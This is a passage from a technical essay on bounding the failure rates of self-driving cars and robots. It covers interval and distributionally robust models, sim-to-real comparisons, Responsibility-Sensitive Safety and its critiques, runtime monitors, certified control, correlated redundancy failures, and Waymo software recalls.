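Treating the intervals as unrelated can loosen the bound more. Suppose a robot passes one crossing and one driveway per trip, and an unknown share of pedestrians run. A runner poses a collision risk of 10⁻⁶ at the crossing and none at the driveway, while a walker poses none at the crossing and 10⁻⁶ at the driveway. If the share of runners is the same in both places, the total risk per trip is 10⁻⁶ whatever that share is. But if the model lets the share differ between them, the worst case is that everyone runs at the crossing and walks at the driveway, which doubles the bound. Suilen and colleagues use the term rectangular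 for sets of models that let such values vary independently. Analysts often accept the looser bound because accounting for dependencies between states can make the worst case much harder to compute.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) applies intervals to automatic braking, using the YOLO11 object detector in the CARLA driving simulator. Its method produces a model that is provably cautious with high probability, so the developer doesn't have to rely on a single estimate of how often the detector sees an obstacle. The intervals account for the limited number of test images, but they can't account for the difference between simulated and real cameras if the images come from a simulator.

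Intervals can also be used to check requirements about endless operation, but the lower limits then matter too. A robot whose chance of opening a door is between 0.01 and 0.5 on each attempt will almost certainly get through eventually, but it might never do so if the lower limit is zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends verification to a broad class of such requirements and derives probabilistic guarantees for intervals learned from samples.

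### Choosing the set of distributions

Distributionally robust methods apply the same idea to a whole probability distribution. The developer fits a distribution and defines an ambiguity set of all the alternatives the developer considers possible, such as all distributions within 0.001 nats of the fitted one. The bound is the highest failure rate under any distribution in the set. The three calculations for a simulated rate of 10⁻⁸ were simple cases of this method.

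If the set contains the true distribution, the bound is valid. A larger set is more likely to contain it but gives a looser bound. For rare failures, the shape of the set matters at least as much as its size, as the difference between 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷ in the table shows. Birrell and colleagues treat each set as a stress test and let the analyst specify how much heavier the tail may be than in the fitted model. Their example uses the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which failed early. An analyst can use such data to choose a plausible starting model, but must rely largely on judgment to decide how much heavier the tail could be.

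*Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) reduces the looseness with a set designed for events that follow Poisson statistics. The set includes upper and lower limits for each rare probability and accounts for how the probability varies between them. The result is less cautious if the decision maker already considers the events rare enough. This reduction in caution therefore depends partly on a prior judgement that a sceptical regulator may not share.

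### Comparing real and simulated runs

A developer can measure the behaviour error by running the same scenarios in the simulator and in reality. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) did this with a robot arm whose control program they had trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. They wanted to know how well the program handled other objects, and they scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success.

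They tested about 120 objects on the real arm, from five starting positions each, and simulated the same tests. They also simulated 700 other objects. To find out what 60 pairs of real and simulated results could show, they drew 60 of the tested objects at random, 100 times over. For each draw, they corrected the simulated average by the average gap in the pairs:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

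Averaged over the draws, the real arm scored 0.246 and the simulated arm 0.188 on the same objects. Adding this difference of 0.058 to the simulated score on the additional objects, 0.174, gives a corrected estimate of about 0.23. The 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 from the 60 real results alone. Badithela and colleagues estimate that simulation reduced the number of real tests needed for this precision by over 25%.

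In a second experiment, which used up to 50,000 additional simulations, adding more soon stopped narrowing the interval because the uncertainty in the average gap remained. Only more pairs, or a simulator that predicts individual results better, can reduce that uncertainty. *Beyond Binary Success*, a 2026 study of robot manipulation, uses a version of the method that calculates separate intervals for the gap and the simulated average and then adds them. It assigns about 90% of the permitted error probability to the gap, for which there are fewer data.

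The results varied with how well the simulator predicted the real outcomes:

| Control program and test | Average real score | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the gap | Benefit from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% fewer real tests |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% fewer real tests |
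| General-purpose, three easier positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The last row is the closest to a safety problem, because the robot almost always succeeded. Its real scores hardly varied, and the simulator couldn't predict which objects would cause failures, so subtracting the simulated scores added more noise than it removed. This problem would be far worse for a car that fails once in 100 million trips.

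The method's guarantee also assumes that the paired and additional objects come from the same distribution. This can be only approximately true, because the paired objects were mostly toy kitchen items and the additional objects came from online collections of 3D models. Narrower intervals can also be less reliable. Badithela and colleagues tested an alternative method called control variates on artificial data with a known average. In some settings its intervals were narrower, but they missed the true value more often than the stated confidence level allowed.

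Developers also have to choose the right outcome to compare. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a robot may place objects as accurately as it did in simulation while exceeding its force limits. Developers who record only task success in each pair would miss the excess force.

### How many pairs a fleet would need

For a failure rate, the dangerous disagreements are scenarios that the car survives in simulation but not in reality. The true rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the probability of such a disagreement. If 60 pairs of simulated and real runs contain none, the 95% upper bound on that probability is 5%. Reducing the bound to 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million pairs, again with no such disagreement. A developer who had completed that many real runs without a failure could bound the failure rate directly, without the simulator.

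Targeted pairs can give a tighter bound. If violent braking occurs on one trip in 100,000, the developer can stage 3,000 representative cases on a test track and simulate the same ones. If there are no dangerous disagreements, the 95% bound on their rate is one in 1,000 violent-braking cases, or 10⁻⁸ per trip. This applies the idea behind importance sampling to real tests, and it has the same weakness, because the bound doesn't cover disagreements in ordinary driving, where the car might brake for no reason because of a flaw that the simulator lacks.

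Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate the gap separately for each situation by comparing the equations for a small wheeled robot with a detailed simulator. For many sampled positions and every possible control input, they run the simulator repeatedly and compare its average next position with the one the equations predict. They then fit a function that exceeds the observed gaps and add a margin for positions between the samples. A controller can use this function to keep further from obstacles where the equations are less accurate.

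Random variation in the simulator was important. A controller from an earlier method, which assumed that the simulator always gives the same result, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point. The new function bounds only the gap in the average next position, so a developer still has to allow for variation around that average. The proof also limits the chance of error at each sampled position and input separately. For the bound to hold at all of them at once, a developer has to add up those chances, and keeping the total small requires more runs at each point. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely matches reality, so the gap between the simulator and a real robot still has to be measured.

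In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) use the simulator only to train new versions of a control program, and don't rely on it for the safety claim. Before deploying a new version, they estimate its expected harm from real data collected by an older, safe version, weighting the data by how likely the new version would have been to act the same way. They use a betting method like the one for repeated checks of a driving record, so the test stays valid however often they check the results. A poor simulator may therefore produce versions that take longer to approve, but it can't invalidate the guarantee.

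The developer needs to start with a safe version that sometimes takes the actions the new version prefers, because otherwise its data contain no evidence about those actions. The weights also multiply over a long trip, as they do in simulated traffic, so the method works best when the new version differs only slightly from the old one.

### Scenarios that the model leaves out

A traffic model may omit some scenarios. Burton calls this ontological uncertainty and lists it among the causes of failures in machine learning. If a scenario occurs on the road but has zero probability in the model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite and no ratio cap exists, so neither measure can be used. Total variation distance remains finite, but it is at least as large as the share of real scenarios that the model can't produce.

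A developer can put a limit on that share. Suppose the developer fixes a catalogue of scenario types, then records 10 million new encounters, and all of them fit. With 95% confidence, fewer than three encounters in 10 million fall outside the catalogue. Since nobody knows how the car would behave in those, a cautious developer counts them all as failures and adds 3 × 10⁻⁷ to the failure rate, which is 30 times the simulated rate of 10⁻⁸.

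The formula doesn't apply if the developer keeps adding types to the catalogue as they appear. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate for that case in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. It puts the probability that the next encounter is of a new type at roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of encounters. If 50 types have each appeared once in 10 million encounters, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is not an upper bound, and it assumes that encounters are independent and that traffic doesn't change.

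Both calculations depend on how finely the catalogue divides traffic into types. If "pedestrian crosses the road" is a single type, a pedestrian in a costume that the camera fails to recognise doesn't count as new. If the types are detailed enough to distinguish such cases, many ordinary encounters will also be new, and the bound will be too high to be useful.

As long as the traffic and software stay the same, a bound from miles driven covers scenarios that nobody thought to model, because real traffic contains them. The operating record can also expose a model that leaves something out. If a model predicts 10⁻⁸ failures per mile, the chance of two or more failures in 10 million miles is only about 0.5%. A developer who sees two should look for a missing scenario or an error in the simulated car before trusting the model again.

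### Learned traffic models

Models in formal proofs need explicit assumptions, such as a maximum disturbance or a probability for every transition, and nobody can write down correct ones for a whole city. Assumptions that are too narrow exclude unusual scenarios, while assumptions wide enough to include everything make the bound too loose to use. For this reason, He and colleagues argue for learning the scenario distribution from data. They suggest using generative models, which learn to produce new scenarios that resemble recorded ones. Where no general distribution exists, they suggest that large language models could supply knowledge about the factors that matter.

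There is a strong case that learning makes models more realistic, because a generative model can learn from recordings how drivers negotiate a narrow street, which an engineer would struggle to express in equations. He and colleagues also expect learning to reduce or even avoid the limitations of explicit assumptions, which is harder to accept. A learned model still depends on the assumptions that its training data represent the roads where the car will drive and that what it has learned from common events extends to rare ones. These assumptions are implicit in the choice of data, network and training method, where a reviewer can't easily find them.

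The usual training method makes this a particular concern for rare failures. Many generative models are trained to give recorded traffic as high a probability as possible. With enough data, this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model, which does little to keep the probabilities of rare events accurate. Suppose a dangerous scenario has a true probability of 10⁻⁶ and the model gives it 10⁻⁹. The error adds only about 6 × 10⁻⁶ nats to the divergence, too little to notice in an ordinary test, but it makes the simulated risk from that scenario 1,000 times too low.

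Explicit assumptions are easier to challenge. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate how often an image classifier errs by combining evidence of its robustness with an operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in use. Because the profile is specified separately, a reviewer can question it and see how much the estimate changes if it is wrong.

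A developer can do something similar with a learned traffic model by publishing the frequencies it implies for events that matter to the car, such as violent braking or pedestrians on unlit roads, and comparing them with recordings not used in training. If violent braking is half as common in the model as in those recordings, the developer can correct the weights or raise the cap M. For events too rare to appear in the recordings, the developer still has to state and justify a cap.

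## Proving part of the operating domain safe and measuring the rest

A developer who can't prove a car safe in every scenario may still be able to prove it safe in most of them. He and colleagues therefore divide the scenarios in two. For a region Ω, such as following another car on a dry road, the developer proves that no failure occurs. For everything outside Ω, the developer uses statistics to bound the residual risk. The two conditions are

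f(s) = 0 for every s in Ω

P(s is outside Ω) × P(failure, given that s is outside Ω) < θ

Suppose a car fails in one scenario in 100 million, and one scenario in 10,000 lies outside Ω. All failures then occur outside Ω, where the failure probability is 10⁻⁴. A developer who simulates only scenarios outside Ω needs about a million runs, instead of 10 billion, to estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 10%. The developer also has to know how often the car leaves Ω and draw the scenarios outside it in their natural proportions.

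He and colleagues also conclude that the behaviour error shrinks, because scenarios inside Ω no longer contribute to it. Their conclusion assumes the real car never fails in Ω, but the developer has proved this only for a model of the car. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that real systems may fail in scenarios that a model has verified as safe. The developer therefore has to count violations of the proof's assumptions as part of the residual risk.

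### The argument against counting miles

The best-known attempt to prove part of driving safe is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from a human rate of about 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour of driving and assume that the public will want machines to be 1,000 times safer. Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour takes on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and the developer would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

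Driving 30 billion miles without a death supports the target with only 63% confidence, and 95% confidence requires 90 billion. However, the target is 100 times stricter than the EU's indicative criterion. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour, 900 million miles without a death would support the EU figure with 95% confidence, and Waymo would drive that far in about four years at its present pace. The objection about software changes is harder to answer because it applies to any target.

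Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't think simulation solves the problem. A simulator may predict the accident rate of one driving program very well, but a new program might, once in 100 million times, do something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't react to it as people would, the simulator won't reproduce the resulting crashes. A developer therefore has to validate the simulator again for each new program.

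### A promise about blame

No proof can show that a car in ordinary traffic will never crash. A car surrounded by others on a busy highway cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car can rule out such a crash only by staying off the road.

They instead aim to prove that the car never causes an accident. RSS is a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. From these rules, the researchers derive safe distances and a "proper response" to each dangerous situation. A road user who doesn't respond properly is responsible for the resulting collision.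 The researchers prove that if everyone always responded properly, there would be no collisions.

A car can follow these rules and still hit someone. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and the car has a green one, RSS allows the car to assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, it hits her but is not responsible under RSS. In some collisions, neither party is responsible. For example, the car ahead may swerve at the last moment around a stationary vehicle that the car behind could not see. At 30 m/s, with brakes that deliver 10 m/s², the car behind would need a gap of about 45 metres to stop in time, and gaps in highway traffic are often much shorter.

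The value of such a proof therefore depends on how the guarantee defines failure. If it counts only crashes the car causes, as RSS defines cause, Ω can include much of ordinary traffic. If it counts every crash regardless of fault, as Waymo's statistics do, the pedestrian's death is a failure, and the developer has to include such cases in the residual risk.

### The safe following distance

RSS is easiest to understand for two cars in one lane. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car must leave at least

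d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time it accelerates by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

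Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The terms are 10, 0.4, 57.8 and 25 metres, so the safe distance is 43.2 metres. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance | Gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m | 2.2 seconds |
| Front car brakes at 9.81 m/s² | 47.8 m | 2.4 seconds |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 62.4 m | 3.1 seconds |
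| Response takes 1 second | 62.6 m | 3.1 seconds |
| Front car can stop instantly | 68.2 m | 3.4 seconds |
| Rear car can brake at only 1 m/s² | 216.5 m | 10.8 seconds |

If the rear car follows at a distance of 43.2 metres but can brake at only 3 m/s², it hits the front car at almost 11 m/s in the worst case, about half its original speed.

The proof that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front is by induction. A collision can happen only after the distance has become unsafe. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room to stop, and the proper response requires it to brake at a rate of at least b once the response time is over. It therefore either regains a safe distance or stops in time, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe.

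The car can apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and then obey the strictest limit. This avoids the joint models that made model checking require so much computation.

### What the computer-checked proof covers

Because proofs on paper can contain mistakes, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked this part of RSS in *Slow Down, Move Over* with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They proved that two cars in the same lane never collide if they follow the rules, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. The proof covers every controller that stays within the permitted accelerations. They also proved that the required distances are minimal, meaning that a collision would be possible if the cars started any closer.

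The key to the proof is a condition that stays true throughout the drive. If x_r and x_f are the positions of the cars, then

x_r + v_r² / (2b) ≤ x_f + v_f² / (2B)

In words, if both cars brake now, the rear car stops before it reaches the place where the front car stops.

Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement, such as lane changes, for future work. They also left out tyre friction, because with it the equations of motion would no longer have simple solutions. They translated controllers into Python with a proof that the translation preserves safety, but that proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

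In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) identified a case where the distance formula is wrong and derived a corrected one. The formula compares only where the cars stop, so if the rear car has the better brakes, it can miss a collision while they are still moving. If b is 8 and B is 4 in the example above, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car needs 2.4 metres to avoid such a collision.

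This doesn't contradict the computer-checked proof, which, like the original proof, assumes that b is smaller than B. But a developer could easily violate that assumption by using a low value of B for a heavy truck ahead and a high value of b for a car with excellent brakes.

### Friction, perception and other drivers

Koopman and colleagues' objections carry particular weight because their paper came from a joint project to check and improve RSS, and co-author Weast worked at Intel, Mobileye's parent company. Their main concern is that the formula requires numbers a car doesn't have.

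On a flat road, the hardest possible braking is roughly the coefficient of friction times 9.81 m/s². On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, that is about 1 m/s², which gives the safe distance of 216.5 metres in the table. A 5% downhill slope halves this braking and raises the safe distance to about 450 metres. Bends also reduce braking, because tyres that are turning the car have less grip left to slow it. If the tyres can provide 7 m/s² and a bend uses 5 m/s², at most √(7² − 5²), or 4.9 m/s², is left for braking. Hot or wet brakes, worn tyres and interactions with the stability control can reduce braking further.

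A developer could assume icy hills everywhere, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that anyone would want to use a car that drove so cautiously.

The front car may also brake harder than expected. Most vehicles can't brake at more than about 9.81 m/s², but better tyres or brakes can raise the limit, and nobody can tell from behind which cars have them. If the rear car keeps 43.2 metres, the safe distance for B = 8, and the front car brakes at 9.81, they could collide at up to 6 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that every driver has to make some such assumption and that regulators should set the values. A legal value for B would determine who is to blame for a collision, but some cars could still brake harder than that value.

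The formula also depends on accurate perception. If the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the calculated distance is 5.3 metres too short, and if they miss the front car, the car behind doesn't apply the formula. Koopman and colleagues point out that a run of bad measurements always has some probability, however small, and that a moving car doesn't have time to take enough extra readings to make that probability negligible.

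Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use statistics for this part of the problem. They argue that developers can test perception, unlike planning, on recorded data, because what a car sees depends much less on how other road users react to it. They expect about 10⁵ hours of recordings to be enough to check perception in a car with redundant sensors against the limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. That estimate assumes the sensors fail independently.

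Safety proofs based on control barrier functions depend on similar assumptions. A control barrier function h is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. At every moment the controller must keep

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

so h can fall only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and never becomes negative. Now suppose the brakes respond imperfectly and h can fall faster than the controller intends by up to δ. Then h can drop to −δ/γ. If h measures the spare distance in metres, with γ = 0.5 per second and δ = 1 metre per second, the car may come up to two metres too close.

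*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) reports such a discrepancy in experiments with a real truck, whose acceleration differed from what the controller had commanded. The paper uses the measured discrepancy to design a more robust controller. *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that a car steering by camera generally crashed more often while trying to avoid obstacles as its state estimate became less accurate.

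### Smaller domains with their own proofs

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain into many small operational design domains, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry roads and another icy hills. Each has its own limits on braking and friction, and the developer proves the car safe within those limits. The car can then follow other cars closely on dry roads and leave more distance on ice.

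They considered putting probability distributions for friction and braking into the RSS formula, but this would lose much of the benefit of a formal proof. They also don't want to call a value the worst case if it holds only most of the time, which "simply buries the problem". In their scheme, the uncertainty is about whether the car has chosen the right micro-ODD.

This uncertainty is part of the residual risk. Suppose a car mistakes an icy road for a dry one once in a million miles, and one in 100 of these mistakes leads to a crash because the car ahead brakes hard. The mistakes then add 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile. The developer still needs data to estimate both rates, but these are much more precise questions than whether the car is safe in winter.

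### The cost of measuring the rest

Suppose the car leaves Ω in one mile out of 10,000 and fails with probability at most 10⁻⁴ each time. The residual risk is then at most 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. About 30,000 departures from Ω without a failure would support the 10⁻⁴ bound at 95% confidence.

The fleet would have to drive 300 million miles to meet these encounters on the road. That many miles without a failure would support a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per mile even with no proof, so dividing the domain reduces the driving required only if testers stage or simulate the encounters. A test crew working around the clock and staging one every ten minutes could complete 30,000 in about seven months.

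The staged encounters have to resemble the real ones. Suppose one in 1,000 real departures from Ω involves black ice on a bend, where the car always crashes, but the crew never stages this. Then the true failure probability outside Ω is at least 10⁻³, ten times the limit, even if the car passes every test.

The developer also has to measure how often the car leaves Ω, which is much easier because departures are far more common than crashes. If a fleet records 1,000 departures in ten million miles, the upper limit on the departure rate at 97.5% confidence is about 6% above the observed rate. For 95% confidence overall, the limit on the failure probability must also hold at 97.5% confidence, which raises the number of staged encounters to about 37,000.

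This count includes only departures from Ω that someone notices. The car that misclassifies ice as dry road still appears to be inside Ω, and the 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile from this error would double the total risk.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A runtime monitor is a program that checks, while the car is driving, whether the conditions of the proof still hold. Strauss and Mitsch used a method called ModelPlex to generate theirs automatically from the verified model. The monitor compares measurements from before and after each control decision to check whether the model allows the change. For two cars driving in the same direction, it checks that both accelerations are within their limits while the distance is safe. Once the distance is unsafe, the rear car must be braking hard enough or standing still.

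They tried this in simulation with a faulty controller that kept accelerating when it should have braked. The monitor raised an alarm early enough that the proper response would still have prevented the collision.

Some alarms can come only after the proof has stopped applying. A car can check its brake temperature or the wetness of the road in advance and increase its following distance, but it can't detect that the car ahead can brake at 9.81 m/s² until that car does so. A crash is still unlikely, because the formula combines several worst cases. For example, if the rear car is holding a steady 20 m/s when the front car brakes, and can itself brake at 8 m/s², it needs a gap of only about 15 metres and has 43.

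Monitors can also supply data on the residual risk. If every car in a fleet records when a vehicle ahead exceeds the assumed B, the developer soon knows how often this happens. But a monitor that uses the same cameras and software as the rest of the car will usually miss the same events they do.

### Certified control

Engineers have long used simple controllers to supervise complicated ones. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller runs the system, and a simpler, thoroughly checked one takes over before the system reaches a state it cannot recover from. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a backup controller based on the control laws of the older 747. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that this approach works less well for driverless cars, where recognising the surroundings is harder and more error-prone than controlling the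 car. Both controllers rely on the same perception software, which nobody can fully verify.

They argue that giving the monitor its own simple perception doesn't solve this. A monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. For example, a monitor might brake when at least 10% of the reflections from a laser scanner come from nearby. In heavy snow it may stop the car on an empty road, yet it can still miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. To distinguish snow from motorcycles, it would need complicated software, which is hard to verify.

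In certified control, the main software must give the monitor evidence that its next action is safe. For example, to continue straight ahead, it selects laser readings that cover the path. Each reading shows that nothing blocked the beam between the car and the point of reflection. The sensor signs its readings digitally so that the main software can't alter them. The monitor verifies the signatures and checks whether the readings are far enough away and close enough together to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. If the evidence is insufficient, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

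The main software can use neural networks to remove the snowflakes, and the monitor can reject the evidence if the software makes a mistake. Only the monitor, the sensors, the low-level controls and the brakes and steering have to be trustworthy. This leaves much less code to verify, which matters because verification is laborious. Jackson and colleagues cite an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines whose proof took 25 to 30 person-years. They tested their design on a model race car and formally verified the check of the laser data. Their appendix describes similar checks for following lanes by camera, which they had not yet verified.

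The evidence has physical limits. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a thin pole could stand between them. Even if the path is clear now, a pedestrian could step into it a second later. To cover the next few seconds, the developer still needs assumptions about how other people move, such as those in RSS, and has to measure how often people break them.

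## When failures are not independent

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' estimate of the recordings needed to check perception assumes that a car's sensors fail independently. Two events are independent if one occurring doesn't change the probability of the other. We can multiply their probabilities to get the chance that both occur only if they are independent. The bounds from driving records make the same assumption, because the chance of a clean record, e^(−λn), is a product with one factor for each mile. The assumption is a poor approximation for common-cause failures, in which several components or vehicles fail for the same reason.

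### Redundancy inside one car

Engineers often give a car two channels that do the same job, so that it fails only if both fail. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸. But suppose 1% of each channel's misses come from something that blinds both, such as spray from a truck. These shared misses alone have a probability of 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times higher. If engineers then make each channel ten times more reliable but 1% of the misses are still shared, the probability that both miss falls only about tenfold, instead of the hundredfold it would fall if the misses were independent.

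For software, doubts about independence go back to an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without working together, and the researchers ran all of them on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

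Programmers who never meet can make the same mistakes because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 0.02% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random half of those and on no others. Each program then fails with probability 10⁻⁴. Both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, so the probability that they fail together is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 5,000 times what it would be if their failures were independent.

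Neural networks have a similar problem. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, use this approximation for two networks that each fail with a small probability p:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. With p = 10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.01, the result is again about 10⁻⁶. The second network can reduce the failure probability by at most a factor of 1/ρ, however good both networks are.

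Gottschalk and colleagues examined whether redundancy could make perception testing affordable. By their most favourable estimate, direct evidence that a car's perception is safe enough would require 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Using two networks that fail independently would reduce the requirement to 52 million images, but a correlation of only 0.01 between their failures would raise it to 37 billion.

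A developer can't easily prove that the correlation is low, either. To get the full benefit, ρ must be about as small as p, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that confirming this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Evidence about shared failures comes from tests in which both networks fail, and those are as rare as failures of the system itself.

They also measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or photographs. It was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs when both networks learned from the same images. Separate training images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while different network designs or starting weights made almost no difference. The networks trained on separate images each misread about 10% of the letters. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.1% of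 letters, but a correlation of 0.58 implies about 6.5%. The correlation was close to 1 for the images on which the networks were most confident, so when one made a confident mistake, the other nearly always made a mistake too.

The researchers then trained networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made each network less accurate. Giving the networks different views of an object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but not well enough to justify multiplying the probabilities. These networks were wrong on 9% to 34% of images, so the correlations may not carry over to a car that combines cameras, laser scanners and radar, and its developer would have to measure them.

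Redundancy can also increase false alarms. A car that brakes whenever either of two channels reports a pedestrian also brakes for every false alarm from either channel. A car with three channels could instead brake only when at least two agree, but it would then miss a pedestrian in a blind spot that two channels share.

### Two fleets with the same failure rate

A fleet of about 16,700 cars that fail once in 100 million miles has two expected failures a year. In one such fleet, failures are independent. In another, cars normally never fail, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty software release causes 200 failures at once. The second fleet also averages two failures a year (0.01 × 200).

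| | Independent failures | Shared faulty release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a year without failures | 13.5% | 99% |
| Chance of 10 or more failures in a year | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1% |
| Chance of 200 or more failures in a year | practically 0 | 1% |
| Chance of ten years without failures | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 90% |

A guarantee that limits only the failure rate does not distinguish between these fleets. But a year with ten or more failures is over 200 times more likely in the second fleet, where hospitals and emergency services would have to deal with 200 failures at once.

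After the second fleet drives two billion miles over ten years without a failure, the usual formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ failures per mile, but the true rate is 10⁻⁸, almost seven times higher. The fleet has a 90% chance of producing this false bound, although the method should be wrong at most 5% of the time. The operator would need 299 years without a faulty release to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 1%.

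The average does put some limit on large losses. If X is the number of failures in a year, Markov's inequality states that

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a

The chance of a or more failures in a year can't exceed E[X]/a, because otherwise those years alone would raise the average above E[X]. With an average of two failures a year, the chance of ten or more is at most 20%, and the chance of 200 or more is at most 1%. The second fleet reaches the 1% limit exactly, so the average alone can't give a stronger bound on the chance of 200 or more failures.

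### Adding a limit on simultaneous failures

To guarantee against mass failures, an operator has to state how many failures are too many, how close together in time they must be to count as one event, and the maximum probability of such an event. For example, the operator could claim that the chance of more than 20 failures from one cause within a day is below 0.1% a year.

To support this claim, the operator can list the causes that could affect more than 20 cars and put an upper limit on the yearly probability of each. If the limits are 0.05% for a faulty release, 0.03% for a lost data link and 0.01% for an error in a shared map, the probability that at least one of them occurs in a year is at most 0.09%. Adding the limits is valid even if the causes are related. The operator also has to allow for causes missing from the list, and for the small chance that more than 20 unrelated failures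 fall on the same day.

The definition of failure also matters here. A car that stops in its lane may harm nobody, and crash statistics will not include it, but a hundred cars stopping together can block an ambulance.

### Faults shared by Waymo's cars

Waymo's school bus recall shows how one release can put the same fault in every car. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the fault appeared with a software version of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles. The new version changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights classified themselves as blocking it and drove on.

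All 3,067 vehicles with this software had the fault. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to it. The company dates the first known case to 22 September. It decided on a fix on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after that first case. At its present pace, Waymo's fleet drives more than 32 million miles in eight weeks.

A second fault involved construction zones on freeways. One Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 3,871 affected vehicles, 100% of them with the defect. The 13 events fell on only three days. Many cars can come to the same closure, and all of them run the same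 software.

Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May. It paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). It installed new software in June and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, though *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

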